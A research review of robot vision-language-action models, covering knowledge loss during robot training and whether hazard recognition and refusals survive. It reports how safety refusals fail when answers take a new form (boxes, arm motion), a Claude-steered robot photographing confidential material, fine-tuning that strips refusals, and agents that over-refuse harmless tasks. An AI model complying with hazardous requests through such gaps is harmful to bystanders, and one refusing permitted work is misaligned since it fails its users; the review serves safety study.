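Whenever Driess and colleagues blocked the expert's gradients, they also trained on action tokens. Hancock and colleagues tested all four combinations of these two choices, using a reimplementation of π0.5 and a version of MolmoAct2. Within each family, the four models had the same data, architecture and training schedule. The table shows the share of each task's steps that the robot completed, averaged over three simulated tasks with 50 trials each.

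| Expert's gradients | FAST tokens in training | π0.5 reimplementation | MolmoAct2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | Yes | 19.5% | 22.0% |
| Blocked | No | 10.3% | 14.5% |
| Let through | Yes | 30.7% | 24.3% |
| Let through | No | 32.9% | 36.5% |

With the gradients blocked, removing the tokens lowered both models' scores by a third or more, which confirms that insulation depends on them. But both models scored higher with the gradients let through. The tokens then no longer helped, and MolmoAct2 did better without them. Insulation therefore seems to reduce robot skill, which the earlier comparison with π0 didn't reveal. Each combination was trained only once, so the smaller gaps may not be reliable.

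The team also trained a driving model that writes a short explanation before it steers, such as which road user it is reacting to. A separate classifier judged whether each explanation matched a reference. The team compared models trained with and without action tokens under three training schedules, each with the gradients blocked and with them let through, for a total of six pairs. On 1,434 ordinary scenes, the classifier accepted more explanations from the model trained with action tokens in all six pairs, by 0.9 to 8.1 percentage points. On 273 unusual scenes, it accepted more from that model in four of the six.

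So learning to predict action tokens did not make the model worse at writing about the road, and may have made it slightly better. Blocking the gradients did not consistently improve the explanations. But all these models were trained to answer questions and write explanations throughout, so we can infer little from the result about concepts absent from the training data.

### Holding the backbone close to the original

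Anchoring limits how far the backbone's activations can move. Dalal, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment*, keep a frozen copy of the original VLM and run it on the same images and instructions as the VLA. Training then penalises differences between the two. For *U* layers, *N* image and text positions, and *d* numbers per position, the penalty is

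L_anchor = (1 / UNd) Σ_u Σ_i ‖h_{u,i} − h⁰_{u,i}‖²,

where h_{u,i} is the VLA's activation in layer *u* at position *i*, and h⁰_{u,i} is the frozen copy's. The positions that gather information for the movement are exempt. *Don't Blind Your VLA* also uses a frozen teacher, but a different vision model, and only for image patches.

The policy uses no action tokens, and its 0.5-billion-parameter backbone is trained with LoRA. An earlier draft by Dalal and colleagues reports scores on GQA, a benchmark of questions about objects and their relations. The original VLM answered 36.4% of the questions correctly. Ordinary robot training lowered this to 13.5% after 2,500 steps and 2.3% after 10,000, while the anchored model still scored 35.3%.

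Severe losses can therefore occur without any action tokens, and LoRA doesn't always prevent them. The model in *Actions as Language* was 24 times as large and kept writing English during training, and either difference could explain why it did better. Many GQA questions need only a yes or no, so a score of 2.3% suggests that the small model had largely stopped giving usable answers. But its text activations had changed too. In the last layer, their CKA similarity to the original VLM's had fallen to 0.34, compared with more than 0.95 in every layer of the anchored model.

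The full method adds a second loss, called alignment, which trains the backbone to predict a word for the direction of motion from the same image it acts on. To choose the correct word, the software averages each recorded chunk of motion and finds the axis with the largest movement. The six options are "up", "down", "left", "right", "forward" and "backward". The table gives average success on two harder versions of LIBERO. LIBERO-PRO rewords instructions and swaps or moves objects, and LIBERO-Plus changes things such as lighting and camera angle.

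| Training | LIBERO-PRO | LIBERO-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 61.0% | 85.1% |
| Frozen backbone | 43.1% | 59.9% |
| Anchoring | 68.1% | 87.3% |
| Anchoring and alignment | 71.9% | 90.3% |
| The same, with the six words shuffled | 61.4% | 84.9% |
| The same, with words such as "purple" | 63.3% | 85.7% |

The anchored backbone stays very close to the original, but the policy performs far better than one with a frozen backbone. Robot control seems to need only small changes in how a VLM processes images and text, so most of the change in ordinary training was avoidable.

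In the last two rows, the shuffled and unrelated words carry the same information about direction as the correct ones, but using them removed most of the gain, including the part that anchoring achieves alone. This suggests that the name of a movement matters. Rare action tokens are a milder case than "purple", which has a strong meaning of its own. The output layer was also frozen in this experiment, so its row for "purple" couldn't adapt to a new use.

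The policy that did best on robot tasks, trained with both anchoring and alignment, kept only about 65% of the original GQA accuracy, while anchoring alone kept 97% in the earlier draft. On a real arm, the team trained policies to pick up a green mug and then asked for a pink one. After ordinary training, the arm picked up the green mug in 90% of 20 trials. With anchoring and alignment, it always picked up the pink mug but placed it correctly in only 40% of trials.

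The comparison with ordinary training is fair because both policies share a backbone, data and training length, but the comparison with Knowledge Insulation is less fair. In the draft, the insulated baseline blocked the gradients but apparently had no action tokens, and it scored 48.0% on LIBERO-Plus. Driess and colleagues warn against that combination. The current paper adds FAST tokens to the baseline and reports 72.4%, still below ordinary training. However, this result comes from a short LoRA run on a small model, whereas Driess and colleagues built the method for long training on varied robot data.

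### Do the words match the movement?

Dalal and colleagues also tested whether a VLA's stated intention agrees with what it does. At the same moment in a recording, they asked the model in words which way the arm should move and recorded the movement it produced. They tested ChatVLA, the first MolmoAct and Magma, all of which had trained on image-and-text data. The last column isn't from the paper. It gives the agreement to expect if words and movements were unrelated, which for accuracies *p* and *q* is

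pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)/5,

assuming that wrong answers spread evenly over the other five directions.

| | Words correct | Movement correct | Words and movement agree | Expected if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatVLA | 20.3% | 20.4% | 20.9% | 16.8% |
| MolmoAct | 22.6% | 48.3% | 15.5% | 18.9% |
| Magma | 27.3% | 28.0% | 17.2% | 18.1% |

In MolmoAct and Magma, which both take over rare tokens, the direction the model gives in text is almost unrelated to the direction of its actions. MolmoAct's movements were correct about twice as often as its text answers. This fits the disconnection view, but the test concerns a gripper's next movement, which an ordinary VLM may never have learned to describe. The comparison did not include the original VLMs, so it can't show that robot training broke an existing link.

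### A second route for vision

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *UAM*, call the loss of general ability during robot training the "embodiment tax". If *S* is a model's average score on question-answering benchmarks, the tax is

Δ = 1 − S(VLA) / S(VLM).

They measured it by training two VLMs on the simulated CALVIN tasks for 10,000 steps. Either an expert running alongside the VLM, as in π0, or a small network attached to the end of the VLM produced the movements. Neither uses action tokens. The taxes below are calculated from the paper's scores.

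| VLM and action module | Robot score | Question answering | Embodiment tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, frozen | 30.1 | 74.3 | 0% |
| Qwen2.5, parallel expert | 66.0 | 37.9 | 49% |
| Qwen2.5, network at the end | 71.1 | 0 | 100% |
| PaliGemma, frozen | 22.2 | 53.2 | 0% |
| PaliGemma, parallel expert | 70.2 | 10.8 | 80% |
| PaliGemma, network at the end | 70.1 | 0 | 100% |

Two of these models score zero, as OpenVLA did on most benchmarks, but neither could have answered with action tokens because it never learned any. Question answering can therefore collapse completely without token takeover. A zero still doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone, because the layers below may have drifted until their output no longer suited the old word rows.

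Zhang, Luo and colleagues blame the use of one encoder to supply both the meaning of a scene and the spatial detail needed for control. Their remedy, UAM, borrows from neuroscience, which distinguishes a pathway for recognising objects from a "dorsal" one that guides movement. UAM adds a Dorsal Expert, a second network that also receives the image and passes what it computes to the action expert. The Dorsal Expert starts from the image-generating part of Bagel, a model that can both understand and create images, and learns to predict how the scene will look later. The loss is L_action + λL_image, and gradients can reach every part of the model.

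After training on 3,000 demonstrations with a two-armed robot, UAM scored 53.7 on MMMU and 83.7 on MMBench, where Bagel had scored 55.3 and 85.0. Across the reported benchmarks, scores fell by less than 5% on average, even though the training included no image-and-text data. UAM also had the best average success of the variants tested with unfamiliar objects and instructions. With the VLM frozen, its performance in several tests stayed close to that of a two-expert model with a trainable VLM, so the second pathway evidently carries much of the information needed for control.

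It is less certain that the second pathway preserved the knowledge. The losses of 49% and 80% come from training on CALVIN, while UAM's figure comes from different robot data. A two-expert model trained on the same 3,000 demonstrations as UAM might also have lost less than it did on CALVIN. The team tried several other Dorsal Experts but ran the full set of question-answering benchmarks only on the final design. The outside baselines, such as OpenVLA and ChatVLA, differ from UAM in both backbone and data. Scoring is also a problem, because *UAM* lists OpenVLA at 0 on MMMU, while *Actions as Language* measured 26.3%.

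Anchoring preserved 97% of a VLM's GQA accuracy without a second visual pathway, which also weakens the case for blaming the loss of knowledge on a single encoder. UAM's extra network has 7 billion parameters, and one UAM prediction takes about 1.5 seconds, compared with 1.3 seconds for a two-expert model of the same kind and 0.25 seconds for the much smaller π0.5.

### Emojis that robots have never seen

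The emoji placement study by Zhang, Yang and colleagues compared several recipes in one codebase built on PaliGemma. Most policies first trained on 913,000 robot recordings, but some started directly from the original PaliGemma. All of them were then trained on demonstrations with emojis and tested on emojis that were not in those demonstrations. The version with action tokens used 256 bins and overwrote PaliGemma's last 256 tokens, which are the 128 outline codes and the last 128 location codes.

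A real robot arm had to touch the named emoji out of three. The table shows successes out of 30 trials, and recognition counted only when the arm reached an emoji.

| Recipe | Touched an emoji | Chose the right one |
|---|---|---|
| Action expert, ordinary training | 30/30 | 11/30 |
| Action tokens | 30/30 | 10/30 |
| VLM kept frozen until the last stage | 28/30 | 20/28 |
| Learned summaries of motion as an extra target | 30/30 | 24/30 |
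| Co-training on printed emojis | 30/30 | 26/30 |

The ordinary policy had little knowledge left to lose, since it scored close to the 10 of 30 trials that guessing would get right. This could explain why action tokens did no apparent harm compared with ordinary training. In simulation, the version with action tokens did somewhat worse at both moving and recognising. The study shows that action tokens don't protect knowledge by themselves, but it can't show whether they would damage a policy that had kept its knowledge.

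The success of co-training also needs to be interpreted with care, because its extra task, naming printed emojis on the same kind of table, was close to teaching the answers. Training the model to name the plain emoji symbols did not help. Practice at naming a symbol was apparently not enough to make the robot act on it, as we would expect if the disconnection view were right.

Skipping the large robot dataset preserved recognition well. In simulation, a policy that started from the original VLM and trained with LoRA chose the right emoji more than 90% of the time. But it needed 20,000 steps to learn the simple movement, while policies with earlier robot training needed 2,000 to 5,000. The real-arm result for the frozen VLM also came after 20,000 final training steps, compared with 5,000 for the others.

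In these studies, a model's knowledge can survive training with action tokens, though it can also collapse when none are used. Whether it survives depends less on action tokens than on what other training the backbone receives and how far the backbone's activations are allowed to move.

| Method | Action tokens? | What it preserved | Cost in robot skill | Fair baseline? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge Insulation | Yes, during training | Instruction following; question answering not measured | None against π0, but less task progress than with gradients let through | Yes for blocking gradients; the later four-way test added the missing case without tokens |
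| Anchoring alone | No | 97% of GQA accuracy | None found; success rose | Yes against ordinary training |
| Anchoring and alignment | No | About 65% of GQA accuracy | None found; success rose further | Yes against ordinary training, doubtful against Knowledge Insulation |
| UAM | No | Over 95% of benchmark scores | None found, but a much larger and slower model | No for knowledge, because backbones or robot data differed |
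| Emoji study: action tokens | Yes | Recognition at chance | None on the real arm, some in simulation | Matched, but the baseline was already near chance |
| Emoji study: motion summaries | No | 24 of 30 emojis | None on the real arm | Yes |
| Emoji study: co-training | No | 26 of 30 emojis | None on the real arm | Partly, because it practised naming printed emojis |
| Emoji study: VLM frozen until the last stage | No | 20 of 28 emojis | Slower to learn the movement | Partly, because its last stage was four times as long |

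## Do hazard knowledge and refusals survive?

A robot that can tell a fork from a power strip may still push one into the other when someone asks it to. To avoid this, a VLA needs three things, and any of them can fail while the other two work:

- *Recognition.* The network represents the request as dangerous.
- *A tendency to decline.* Recognising the danger makes the model less likely to comply. Developers usually train this tendency into chatbots with examples of refusals.
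- *A way to decline.* At least one of the outputs available to the model counts as declining. For a chatbot this is a sentence, and for a robot it might be staying still.

Lost knowledge mainly affects a model's ability to recognise hazards. For example, OpenVLA scores at chance level on traffic and public information signs, which suggests that it would not act on a warning sign. These scores don't show whether it would refuse a request it recognised as dangerous.

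Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, showed that a text model can lose its tendency to refuse while still recognising harm. They fine-tuned three models on 300 harmful requests with compliant answers, after which the models complied with 97% to 98% of harmful coding requests. Linear probes on the late layers still separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC above 0.97. (AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a random harmful request higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) Tian and colleagues trained new probes for each fine-tuned model, so the results show that the information was still present, but the models may have changed how they use it.

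### When only action tokens count

Brohan and colleagues restricted what RT-2 can output. On a robot task, the software samples only valid action tokens, because the robot can't carry out a sentence. On ordinary questions about images, the model can use its whole vocabulary. If *A* is the set of valid action tokens and p(v) is the model's probability for token *v*, the software in effect samples from

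q(v) = p(v) / Σ_{u in A} p(u) for *v* in *A*, and q(v) = 0 for every other token.

Suppose a dangerous instruction leads the model to give "Sorry" a probability of 99%, one motion bin 0.6% and another 0.4%. Under this rule, the software discards "Sorry" and rescales the two bins to 60% and 40%, so the arm moves despite the model's strong tendency to decline.

RT-2 has one action that could serve as a refusal, the flag that ends the episode. But in training this flag marks a completed task, so RT-2 would have to use it to refuse a task without having been trained on any examples of that use.

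OpenVLA has less basis for refusing instructions, even without an output rule. Its robot data pair each instruction with a movement that carries it out, so they contain no examples of declining.

The model could still refuse by holding the arm still, but no single token means "stand still". On the invented arm with a range of −20 to +30 mm, standing still falls near bin 103, whose centre is about 0.1 mm off. The model would have to choose the right bin for every dimension at every step, and it has never been trained to do this in response to danger.

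### Refusals depend on the form of the answer

Safety training can fail to carry over to a new kind of output even without token takeover. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (Shayegani, Krishna et al., 2026) tested five VLMs on 15,401 harmful requests in two forms. The model was asked to answer in words in one form and to mark the answer in the image with a point or a box in the other. In one example, the user wants to know which object to put on a conveyor belt so that it rolls off and injures someone. The model refuses in words but draws the box when asked for one.

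| Average refusal rate | Answer in words | Point or box |
|---|---|---|
| Direct harm | 62.9% | 19.4% |
| Social bias | 75.9% | 16.7% |
| Robot safety | 43.8% | 12.7% |

At least one of these models, Qwen3-VL, writes its boxes as ordinary numbers, so it didn't have to learn new meanings for old tokens. Even so, its refusal rate on direct harm fell from 78.0% when it answered in words to 9.7% when it answered with boxes.

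In one test, the system prompt told the models that they could refuse by returning a tiny placeholder box in the corner of the image. This increased refusals in most cases, but every model tested still refused less often with boxes than in words. VisionReasoner writes out its reasoning before it answers. That reasoning favored refusal on 64.5% of the social-bias requests, but the model still marked a target on more than 99% of them.

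Refusal training worked much better when it used the new output form. Shayegani and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL on several data mixtures, all of which included ordinary requests to locate objects. When the mixture contained refusals only in words, the model's refusal rate on directly harmful requests for bounding boxes fell from 9.7% to 1.8%. When it contained refusals only for box requests, that rate rose to 94.2%, and the model also refused more often in words. Robot data are like the first mixture, or worse, because they contain many examples of compliance in the new form and no refusals.

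The Physical AI Safety Institute's *The Case for Physical AI Safety* describes a similar failure in a robot steered by Claude, a general-purpose language model. Claude refuses to reveal a user's secrets in text, but when asked to photograph confidential material with the robot's camera, it did.

### Was there a refusal to lose?

A VLA can lose refusals only if its backbone had them. Llama 2 comes in a base version, trained to continue text, and a chat version with safety training. Prismatic, the VLM behind OpenVLA, uses the base version. *Prismatic VLMs* (2024) compared the base model with Vicuña, a version fine-tuned for conversation, and found no significant difference in benchmark performance. The Vicuña-based VLMs were wordier and more likely to describe things that weren't there.

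Prismatic's training data included 40,000 text conversations between users and ChatGPT, including some in which ChatGPT declines offensive requests. According to *Prismatic VLMs*, these conversations were the only safety data in fine-tuning, and without them a VLM built on Llama 2 gave openly racist answers. With them, it had "at least a minimal set of safeguards". *Prismatic VLMs* tested these safeguards mostly on racism, xenophobia and gender bias, so it isn't known whether Prismatic would have refused a request to put a phone on a hot stove. OpenVLA's later robot training did not include these conversations.

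PaliGemma, the backbone of π0 and π0.5, is built on the base version of Gemma 2B and has no chatbot-style refusal training. So when π0 carries out a dangerous instruction, that is not evidence that robot training removed a tendency to refuse.

Gemma 3 is a better candidate for such a loss, because a robot policy built on its instruction-tuned version would start with a tendency to refuse. The final training of that version used reinforcement learning with rewards for safety as well as helpfulness, according to *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (Gulati and Raval, 2026).

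### Recognising harm before and after robot training

Models can learn to recognise harm without refusal training, because descriptions of burns and poisonings are common in ordinary text. In *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, Karne and Balaji (2026) tested whether this recognition survives in two model families. One runs from the base Llama 2 through Prismatic to OpenVLA-OFT, and the other from the base Gemma 2B through PaliGemma to π0.5.

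They added different reasons to the instructions for five simulated kitchen tasks, without changing the task or the scene. For "turn on the stove", the harmless reason is that Maria wants to cook when she gets home. The three harmful versions involve a cat that likes to sit on the stovetop. In the first, the speaker wants the cat to learn that the stovetop isn't her spot, which only implies the harm. In the second, the speaker says that the heat will burn her paws. In the third, the speaker says that the goal is to burn them.

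Linear probes were trained to separate the most direct harmful instructions from the harmless ones, then tested on tasks left out of their training. The probes were almost perfect on the language models and VLMs but less accurate on the VLAs.

| Fall in AUROC from VLM to VLA | Harm implied | Harm stated as fact | Harmful aim announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prismatic to OpenVLA-OFT | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
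| PaliGemma to π0.5 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.03 |

This is the closest existing test of hazard recognition before and after robot training, and it shows a partial loss. When the instruction stated the harm as fact, the AUROC was still 0.80 for OpenVLA-OFT and 0.83 for π0.5, well above chance.

The probes may have responded to vocabulary more than to danger. A classifier that only counted words scored between 0.97 and 1.00 on the same instructions. The VLAs' own input embeddings also allowed near-perfect separation, so Karne and Balaji excluded the first quarter of the layers. The fall in AUROC therefore means that a linear probe can recover less of the stated reason from a VLA's later layers. That could happen with any part of an instruction that doesn't affect the movement. Probing for a harmless detail, such as whether the reason mentions an animal, would show whether information about harm fades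 faster than the rest.

The comparison also can't isolate the effect of token takeover. Both VLAs output continuous movements rather than action tokens, although OpenVLA-OFT starts from OpenVLA's weights and π0.5 learned FAST tokens in training. Both had been fine-tuned on LIBERO, which has one fixed instruction for each task, so some of the loss may come from that fine-tuning.

π0.5 completed the task in 97.1% of runs with a harmless reason and in 95.4% to 96.6% of runs with a harmful one. OpenVLA-OFT failed all 560 runs that included a reason, which might look like caution, but in a quarter of those runs the reason was harmless. Karne and Balaji found a simpler explanation. The model could handle an added phrase of three or four words, but not a whole added sentence.

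### Safe and unsafe twins

A robot may leave a dangerous task unfinished because it is clumsy. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *HazardArena*, controlled for this by pairing each dangerous scene with safe ones that require much the same movement. In one pair, the robot puts a power bank on a tray in the safe scene and on a stovetop in the unsafe one. The full benchmark, released in April 2026, has 51 such scenarios covering electrical, fire, chemical, food, privacy, property and personal hazards. The main experiments use ten of them.

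The benchmark records three stages in each episode. The robot *attempts* the task when its hand comes within 10 cm of the relevant object. It *commits* when the hand or object reaches a position just short of the irreversible step, such as above the mouth of a glass. It *succeeds* when it completes the task, which in an unsafe scene means causing the hazard. For example, a robot that moves a battery over someone's drink and then fumbles it has committed but not succeeded.

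Chen and colleagues fine-tuned four VLAs on 1,000 demonstrations of only the safe tasks. The table shows each model's final results averaged over the ten pairs, with about 150 safe and 150 unsafe episodes per pair.

| | Safe: committed | Safe: succeeded | Unsafe: committed | Unsafe: succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 14% | 7% | 13% | 6% |
| VLA-Adapter | 53% | 25% | 44% | 22% |
| NORA | 68% | 28% | 50% | 23% |
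| π0 | 66% | 36% | 61% | 33% |

All four models succeeded nearly as often at the dangerous tasks as at the safe ones. OpenVLA-OFT caused the fewest hazards because it rarely succeeded at the safe tasks either.

The microwave task stands out because π0 committed to the safe version in 35% of episodes, but to putting an egg in the microwave in only 11%. NORA's rate fell from 48% to 8%. The policies may retain some knowledge that eggs can explode in a microwave, or they may have had trouble with an object absent from their training demonstrations. Asking them to put the egg in a bowl would help distinguish between these explanations.

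Hazardous behaviour increased during fine-tuning as the policies got better at the safe tasks. Chen and colleagues call this "hazard amplification". But any policy that ignores danger will get better at both the safe tasks and their hazardous twins as its movements improve. The increase doesn't show that fine-tuning removed any caution, because the early versions were too clumsy for anyone to tell whether they had any.

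The benchmark also does not test token takeover. π0, VLA-Adapter and OpenVLA-OFT output continuous movements, and NORA uses FAST tokens that were added to its vocabulary, so none of the four outputs tokens that once had another meaning.

Chen and colleagues suspect that the backbone retains its knowledge of hazards but that action training suppresses or bypasses it, which is a version of the disconnection view. They point to a separate test in which Qwen3-VL, a 32-billion-parameter VLM, judged the scenes from an image and a description. It identified every electrical, fire and privacy hazard, but no property hazards, such as throwing away valuables. This shows that a large VLM can recognise many of the dangers, but it is weak evidence about PaliGemma, which is about a tenth of the size and was not part of this test.

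### Teaching a robot to decline

Chen and colleagues then added an equal number of refusal demonstrations to the training data. In these, the simulated arm receives a dangerous instruction, starts to approach the objects, then returns to its resting position without carrying out the instruction. Software generated the demonstrations, so nobody had to steer a robot towards an accident.

| | Safe success | Unsafe success | Unsafe: committed |
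|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Adapter, safe demonstrations only | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| VLA-Adapter, with refusals | 0.26 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| π0, safe demonstrations only | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| π0, with refusals | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.06 |

The drop in commitments shows that the policies had not merely become clumsier at the last step. The refusal training also worked for π0 on a real arm, with 100 trials for each instruction. The arm's average success at five dangerous tasks fell from 39.6% to 0.4%, while its success at the safe ones went from 46.0% to 47.4%. It completed the dangerous handover to a "baby", a soft mannequin, in 82% of trials before the training and in none afterwards.

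So a VLA can learn to refuse through movement alone. But this doesn't prove that an inherited refusal survived, and π0's backbone never had refusal training. The refusal demonstrations apparently came from the same kinds of dangerous scenes as the tests, so the policies could have learned which combinations of objects and words call for a return to rest. In simulation, the remaining failures were concentrated where the safe and dangerous versions looked or sounded most alike. Chen and colleagues describe the learned behaviour in such cases as surface pattern matching.

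A policy would give better evidence of inherited knowledge if it refused a type of hazard that its refusal demonstrations left out. For example, it could be trained to refuse electrical hazards and then tested on chemical ones. Shayegani and colleagues ran a test of this kind on VLMs. After training on refusals about direct harm and social bias, Qwen3-VL refused 68.9% of requests for boxes in the robot-safety set, up from 4.9%. None of its training examples came from that set, so it must have drawn on something more general than the requests it was trained on. Nobody seems to have repeated this with a VLA.

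Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, show that declining a task doesn't require hazard knowledge. They trained OpenVLA-OFT to hold still when asked to do one prohibited but harmless task, such as placing a wine bottle on a rack. The policy learned the prohibition from demonstrations in which every movement had been replaced with a command to stay in place, while the gripper kept doing what it was doing.

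They also tested whether a retrained policy could stop partway through a task that the original policy had begun. Some policies trained with other methods never turned on a stove from the starting position, but turned it on in every episode when they took over midway. Others left the bottle task unfinished but dropped the bottle. Tian and colleagues saw a similar problem in text. Their fine-tuned model was at least 90% likely to open with a refusal on 32 requests, but 22 of those requests led to harmful content later in the answer.

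Holding still worked well. After a takeover, the original policy completed the prohibited LIBERO tasks in 99.7% of episodes and the one retrained to hold still in 1.3%, with no recorded drops or other physical incidents. A policy that learned to return to its resting position instead, as in HazardArena, completed the task in 11.6% and had incidents in 4.1%. Liu and colleagues applied their method only to tasks where holding still is suitable. A robot holding a pan over a flame might need to do something else.

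The training must also include permitted tasks. Without them, the policy's success on permitted tasks fell to zero because it had learned to hold still for every instruction.

### Does narrow training weaken safety training?

Research on VLMs gives some reason to expect that robot training would weaken their safety training. Gulati and Raval fine-tuned the instruction-tuned 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on 1,500 examples that paired pictures of faces with racist questions and answers. They then asked it ordinary questions about unrelated pictures. Another model rated each answer's harmfulness from 0 to 100, and they kept the most harmful of three answers to each question. Fine-tuning raised the average score from 1.4 to 70.7.

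The damage grew with the number of weights that training could change. With LoRA matrices of rank 8, the score was 39.1 for questions with pictures but only 1.2 for questions in text alone. At rank 128, the scores were 70.7 and 41.2. A text-only safety test could therefore have missed the problem at rank 8. Gulati and Raval also report a large effect when only a tenth of the training data were harmful. However, they give the same score for that test as for the rank-8 model, 39.12 ± 1.51, so one may be a copying error.

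These results apply only partly to robots, because the training data were hateful and ordinary robot data, such as recordings of a person steering an arm to move a cup, are not. Narrow training alone is evidently not enough to cause this kind of harm. When Gulati and Raval gave their damaged model further narrow training on harmless answers, its behaviour improved, though not completely.

Other features of robot training could still weaken refusals. Every demonstration shows an instruction being carried out, and nothing in the data would preserve refusals. OpenVLA's full fine-tuning can also change far more weights than LoRA can. *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (2024) cites earlier work in which fine-tuning on even a small amount of text could compromise a language model's safety training. The resulting robot model would probably stop refusing instructions without becoming malicious.

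### Is refusal the right goal?

Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, argue that refusal is the wrong model for systems that act. A recipe for a bomb is harmful whoever asks for it, so a model can learn to recognise and withhold it. Deleting a user's account may be either a routine job or a disaster, depending on what the user was entitled to order. If auth(a) is the authority that an action *a* exercises and *A* is the authority the user has granted, the action is acceptable in this respect only if

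auth(a) ⊆ A.

The model usually can't see *A*, so they conclude that no amount of training on inputs and outputs can teach it to respect this limit. They want a separate mechanism to check each action, and models that do a task with as little authority as possible instead of refusing it. They also cite software agents trained to resist malicious instructions, which failed at the first step on 47% to 77% of harmless tasks, compared with 3% for the model without that training.

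Barez (2026) argues in *AI robots can go rogue* that pouring boiling water takes the same movement whether the water lands in a mug or on a child's hand. Barez therefore wants protection that works even when the model is wrong, such as zones around people that the arm can't enter and a physical emergency brake.

The argument from authority is weaker for many household hazards. A fork and a power strip are both visible to the robot, and the instruction names them, so the model has the information it needs to recognise the danger. The owner may also have full authority over both, in which case an authority check would allow the action even though it is a bad idea. *open questions in physical ai safety* calls this a matter of decision safety, meaning whether an action is right in its context, and separates it from action safety, which covers collisions and excessive force. Limits on an arm's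 speed and reach help mainly with action safety.

External checks also misjudge context. Karne and Balaji ran three text filters on their kitchen instructions. The filters flagged 92% to 98% of the requests that stated a harmful aim, but at most 6% of those that only implied one. Human readers recognised the aim in 82% of the implied cases. The judge in HazardArena missed every property hazard. A robot would therefore benefit from a policy that can recognise danger itself, though nobody should rely on that alone. Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026) likewise call for several layers of protection that take context into account in *Beyond alignment*.

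### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have measured a model's refusals both before and after robot actions take over its tokens. HazardArena tests policies only after robot training, and Karne and Balaji test recognition but not refusal. The Physical AI Safety Institute, which includes researchers who steered VLAs through their concept neurons, writes that how inherited representations combine with the new action vocabulary "remains poorly understood".

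A direct test would start from a VLM that reliably declines dangerous requests in words, such as the instruction-tuned Gemma 3. Researchers would train several copies on the same robot data with the same method, and change only the tokens:

1. One copy writes movements in ordinary digits.
2. One uses reserved tokens that never had a meaning.
3. One takes over tokens that the model already used.
4. One learns continuous movements through an action expert, with no action tokens.

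A fifth copy would train for just as long on harmless text and images, to show how much further training alone weakens refusals. Repeating the whole set with LoRA and with full fine-tuning would show whether the tokens matter more when every weight can change.

Every robot policy would also need to learn a way to decline requests for reasons unrelated to danger. The demonstrations could include impossible requests, such as picking up an object that isn't there, where the arm holds still, but none would involve a hazard. If a policy then held still when told to put a fork into a power strip, it would be using a robot action to decline for a reason it learned before robot training.

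The tests would measure the three parts separately. Linear probes, trained on some hazards and tested on others, would measure recognition in the original VLM and in each copy. Text questions, which the model could answer using its whole vocabulary, would show whether it still declines in text. Matched safe and unsafe scenes would show whether it declines in action, and the stages used in HazardArena would distinguish declining a task from failing at it through clumsiness.

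If refusal rates are near 50%, detecting a difference of ten percentage points between two copies with 80% power takes about 400 dangerous requests for each:

n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.10² ≈ 392.

Each copy would also need several training runs.

If all the copies lost their refusals equally, the cause would be the robot data or the training method. If the copy with taken-over tokens lost more than the one with reserved tokens, the tokens' old meanings would have contributed to the loss. And if a copy still declined in words and its probes still detected the hazard, but its arm carried out the request, the refusal would have survived without affecting the arm's actions.
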